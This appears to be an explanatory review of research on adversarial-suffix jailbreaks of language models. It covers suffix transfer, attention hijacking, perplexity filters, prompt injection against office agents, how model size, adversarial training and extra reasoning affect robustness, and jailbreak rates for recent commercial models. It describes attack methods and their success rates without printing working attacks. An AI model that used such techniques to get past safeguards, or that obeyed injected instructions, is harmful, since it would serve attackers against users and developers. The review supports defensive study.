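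Later researchers found transfer less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the procedure and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The suffixes almost never worked on open models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13B version, and suffixes built on the 13B version failed on the 7B version. Even on the 13B version itself, suffixes optimised for it raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

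Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement. Meade and colleagues judged the answers with a classifier called Llama-Guard instead of the "brittle" search for stock phrases used in earlier work. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises that search. But scoring can't explain why results varied so much from one run to the next. Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both Llama-2 models together, and two of them drew no harmful answers from either model.

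### Why a suffix works on a model it was not built for

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer better between two models when one has learned from the other's outputs. Claude-2 had no such relation to the models used to find the suffixes. Its low attack success rate might also be partly due to a filter that seemed to screen messages in Claude's chat interface.

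Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. To measure how similar two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours among the others in each model's internal representation. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Across 20 open models, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer of strong jailbreaks, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

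They then deliberately made models more similar by fine-tuning a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, GCG suffixes built on the student after this training worked better on the teacher than suffixes built before it. The teachers were open models rather than ChatGPT, but the result makes the Vicuna explanation more plausible, since the students were not trained on their teachers' answers to harmful requests.

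Even between similar models, a suffix transfers less well if the search runs too long. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four models, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, even though the loss on the four models continued to fall slowly. The later token swaps apparently fitted the suffix to details of those models that other models did not share. Suffixes can also be fragile when the attacked model is modified. The defence *Snare* (2026) adds a small set of trained weights to a model, and suffixes optimised on the original model had no success on the adapted one.

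The requests and the suffixes differ among themselves too. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models. They used a "refusal direction" v, found by averaging a model's internal activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones. If a is the model's activation on a request and a′ its activation on the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

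push = a · v − a′ · v

Suffixes that caused a larger push away from the refusal direction transferred more often, both to other requests and to other models. Requests that activated the refusal direction less strongly before a suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix built for one worked on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on different ones.

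### Attention just before the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked for the mechanism behind this push. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open Google model, each for a single harmful instruction, and tried them on 741 instructions. They call the share of instructions on which a suffix works its universality. Most suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the best had between 20% and 60%.

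A language model uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks failed. Blocking other paths had much less effect. Blocking the same path still defeated most attacks when the model was forced to begin with an agreeable phrase, so the suffix does more than produce the word "Sure". Copying the attention output at these tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made the failed attack succeed in most cases.

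To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, let Y be the total attention output at the last formatting token in one layer, and Y_T the part of it that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance of T is

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The dominance scores of a prompt's parts add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the contribution of the harmful instruction nearly vanished in the later layers. This fits the push that Ball and colleagues measured, because a model is less likely to refuse a harmful instruction that has little influence on it.

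Suffixes that were more universal also had higher dominance. The rank correlation was strongest in layer 20, at 0.55 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. It held even among attacks that the model refused, so it was not just a result of attacks succeeding. Dominance leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained, but a further experiment supports a causal link. When the researchers changed GCG's loss to reward attention to the suffix, the average universality of the resulting suffixes rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

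A defence based on the same finding needs no retraining. It ranks the attention contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens by attention score and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On 1,500 GCG prompts, this cut success from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two standard tests of usefulness fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the searches that produced these suffixes did not account for the defence, and an attacker who knew of it could look for suffixes that spread their influence over more contributions.

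### Filtering out gibberish

GCG suffixes are mostly nonsense, which in 2023 looked like a serious weakness. Jain and colleagues measured it with perplexity, a score for how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text X of |X| tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/|X|) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

They blocked any prompt that scored higher than every ordinary AdvBench request. This stopped essentially every GCG attack on five open models, as did a version that checked the text in windows of ten tokens. But the first filter also blocked 6% of normal prompts and the windowed version blocked 9%, which is too many for a commercial product unless flagged prompts get a second check.

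Jain and colleagues then attacked their own filter by adding perplexity to GCG's loss. GCG could not satisfy both goals, though an optimiser in vision would be expected to do so easily. As the weight on perplexity grew, the attack soon did worse than the plain request with no suffix. The best compromise was a shorter suffix of ten tokens, which jailbroke the models 52% of the time but got past the windowed filter only 32% of the time. They attributed these results to the weakness of the text optimisers then available.

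Attackers soon found another way to evade perplexity filters by using readable text instead of gibberish. AutoDAN, a 2024 method cited in *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026), evolves coherent prompts that can evade simple detection rules. Perplexity filters have little to detect in such prompts, or in the readable attacks that language models write and refine, so they are now at most one layer of a defence.

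### Suffixes against newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared the two approaches on prompt injection. The targets were AI agents working in a simulated office, bank, travel service and messaging system. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an unauthorised email, so the results don't depend on a judge's view of harm.

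On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, plain-English attacks written by GPT-5 succeeded 45% of the time and GCG attacks 24%. The plain-English search needed no access to the weights and took about 2.4 hours to produce a universal attack, compared with 22 hours for GCG. GCG did no worse with random tokens in place of its gradient shortlist. In the two settings where the researchers tried this, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version 25%. For this task, at least, most of the benefit came from testing many candidates rather than from the gradient.

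Hofer and colleagues then tested other models with GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Larger Qwen3 models followed the injected instruction in 22% to 36% of attempts. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other automated attacks could still work on GPT-5. Plain-English attacks optimised directly against it succeeded in nearly 5% of attempts, and at least one of four universal attacks worked in 30% of the test cases.

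Better search algorithms have made suffixes more effective when the attacker can see the weights. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed search algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones. Their algorithms reached 80% success against an open safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best earlier algorithm. For models whose weights are secret, Rajput and Subramanyam report that attacks succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% to GPT-4o when the attacker could try 100 suffixes on each request. Both models are older than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

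## Whether larger models and more compute improve robustness

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted suffixes that worked on Qwen3-4B, but scale may not be the reason, because developers have also changed the safety training, taught models to reason before they answer and added filters. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers have to separate four quantities: the model's size, the compute used for adversarial training, the compute the model uses to reason before each answer (inference-time compute), and the compute the attacker uses.

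### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied all of these except inference-time compute. Most of them worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, which released a first version of the paper in July 2024. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so they differ mainly in size.

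Most of the tests used classifiers, which are easier to score than chatbots. There were six classification tasks:

- Spam: whether an email is spam
- IMDB: whether a film review is positive
- Helpful: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- Harmless: which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- PasswordMatch: whether two passwords match
- WordLength: which of two words is longer

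A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. An attack counted as a success only if the model had handled the same input correctly without it.

All three attacks added tokens to the end of the input. The simplest tried random sets of ten tokens until one worked. GCG optimised ten tokens separately for each input. BEAST built a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

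Without adversarial training, size helped on only some tasks. On IMDB, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust. On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million. Size helped more consistently on the refusal task, where each larger Qwen2.5 chatbot was harder to attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chatbots, unlike the classifiers, had received.

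The benefit of size also depends on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the number rose 20-fold for GCG, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion. It rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion, for an attack that picks hand-written jailbreak templates at random. Within ten attempts, the templates still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller one. Much of GCG's increase comes from running a bigger model, because GCG tests 128 candidates at each step and each test takes about 15 times as much computation on the larger model.

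*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the sample was small and the models came from five developers and differed in training.

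The scoring was also a problem. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 41% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for Llama-3-8B, partly because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. A language-model judge gave rates of 18% and 17%, though Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels.

### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples and added these to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Because the models became harder to fool, the researchers gradually increased the attack from 8 steps of GCG to 64.

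Within five rounds, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round used more compute, so they needed more compute in total.

Developers rarely know in advance which attacks a model will face, so it matters whether training against one attack protects against others. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the researchers inserted the adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the start, no model of any size resisted reliably.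 That last result comes from a single training run per model, because the attack took a lot of compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of the chatbot Qwen3-4B that its developers trained on adversarial requests in ordinary language. An attack that uses another language model to rewrite requests succeeded 75% of the time on this version and 98% on the original. But GCG succeeded more often on the safety-trained version (67%) than on the original (36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training did not cover the unusual token sequences that GCG finds.

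### When attackers also spend more

In Howe and colleagues' tests, attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, both before and after adversarial training. If p is the success rate and K is the attacker's compute, the relationship is roughly

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀ K + b

where a and b depend on the model, task and attack. With an invented value of 0.5 for a, quadrupling K doubles the odds of success, so a success rate of 10% becomes 18%.

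To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the trend is roughly a straight line, which means that

A = c · Dˢ

A is the attacker's compute, D is the compute spent on adversarial training, s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. At a slope of 1, doubling D would double the compute needed for an attack. All the measured slopes were below 1.

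Suppose the slope is 0.6, a number chosen only for illustration. Doubling the training compute D then multiplies the compute an attacker needs for the same success rate by 2⁰·⁶, or about 1.5. If the attacker's compute also doubles, the attacker has more than enough to maintain that success rate. After ten doublings on each side, both use 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, but an attack with the same success rate needs only 64 times as much. To offset a single doubling by the attacker, the developer would have to use about 3.2 times as much training compute.

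Howe and colleagues still think that defenders could win in the long run, because c was higher for larger models. If a developer doubles D and also moves to a larger model for which c is 1.5 times as high, the attacker needs about 2.3 times as much compute, which is more than the increase in D. If c keeps rising with model size, attacking very large models could eventually take more compute than the training that protects them.

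That projection assumes a trend among models of up to 12 billion parameters continues at much larger sizes. It also assumes attackers keep using the kind of attack the developer trained against, since the slope was worse for the defender when the attack changed. D excludes pretraining the larger model.

Attackers may also save compute by optimising suffixes on a small model and using them against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and these worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. More optimisation on the small model did not raise this rate much.

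### More reasoning before the answer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned longer. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might fill the passage with examples in which the answer was always 42. In another test, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output a particular word.

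In many of these tests, attack success fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Longer reasoning also improved robustness in nearly all tasks when the attacker had white-box access and could optimise input vectors, although the attack still succeeded when it used enough of these vectors.

More inference-time compute helped much less with harmful requests. An attacking model could remove the stated bad intent and ask for general information with both harmless and harmful uses. The target's policy might allow an answer that the grader counted as a successful attack. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix an ambiguous law.

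Results with human testers were more encouraging. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the average did not rise steadily in between. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

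Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of each model's reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by forcing it to stop or continue. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35% with the shortest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

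These results counted only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text instead, more reasoning made the results worse. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt injection tests in which the reasoning stayed free of malicious content fell from about 90% to below 20%. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something unsafe. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance of at least one unsafe token in L tokens is at least

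1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With a hypothetical risk of 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This is a serious problem if the attacker wants a secret and can read the reasoning. It matters less if the attacker needs the model to take an action and the final answer is still safe. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely, because some models call outside tools while they reason.

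Longer reasoning was also less effective against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced attack success only from 46% to 39% in OpenAI's image test. The paper proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model thoroughly confused by an altered image cannot follow a safety instruction about that image, however long it reasons.

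To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. They told each model to trust a short text over the image if the two conflicted, and repeated the text up to five times as a crude way to add compute. The average number of steps an attack needed rose from 25 to 63 for the model with the most adversarial training, but only from about 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA.

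The contrast was smaller in a second test, in which models reasoned step by step about 200 altered images. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for LLaVA and by 9.5 and 11 points for the two adversarially trained versions. The researchers report no significant benefit for LLaVA because they set the threshold at 1%, but its p-value of 0.042 would be significant at the usual 5%.

### Newer versions of Claude

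In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks against each model. In tree search, an attacking model generates several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones based on the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without feedback from the target. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

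| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Prompts that received any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust. Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mostly from leaving more prompts unanswered, but its advantage against persuasion remained when Franco counted only answered prompts. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and encodings, which Franco tried on the two older models, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

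The decline in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be smaller than it looks, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under tree search, so it was not less robust in every test.

### The model and the filters around it

A product can block a harmful answer that its model would give. *SoK* sorts defences by whether they act on the input, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in fine-tuning, during text generation, or on the finished output. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The experiments by Howe and colleagues concern the model itself, and Franco did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring.

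In July 2026, FAR.AI tested products with their safeguards in place. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers searched for universal jailbreaks by combining common jailbreak techniques, either at random or with guidance from an expert. A jailbreak counted as universal if it drew detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in an area such as cyberattacks, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave.

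Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert guidance raised these numbers to 385 and 231. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that both models could be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000.

FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 is compatible with Franco's 620 confirmed harmful answers from the same model, because their tests differed. Franco counted success on individual requests and let the attacker learn from replies. FAR.AI required one attack to work on most questions in an area and excluded attacks that adapt to refusals.

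The leaderboard also can't show how much of the protection comes from the model itself. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers combine refusal training with monitors that read the input, the reasoning and the output. The monitors can also block harmless questions. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the service treated it as a biology question and switched to an Opus model. Grok and Gemini were much more robust on biological weapons than on chemical, nuclear or explosive ones. Size can't explain this difference, because a model is the same size whatever the topic. Gleave attributes it partly to developers building safeguards for biology first.

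A test is easier to pass if it excludes adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence being tested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to break 12 published defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the success rates above 90%, although the defences' original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Such evaluations often rely on fixed sets of old attacks, or on weak search algorithms that are not adapted to the defence. As the GPT-2 test showed, the failure of these attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The same caution applies to the 5% rates that Howe and colleagues reached, because they used GCG for both training and testing.

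Skilled people can still jailbreak frontier models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the team jailbroke every frontier model it tested, though the attacks had become much harder. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many turns, after doubting for a decade that anyone would solve adversarial robustness. The attacker has to keep the model complying for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor. Gleave is less optimistic about requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's filters and which FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break.
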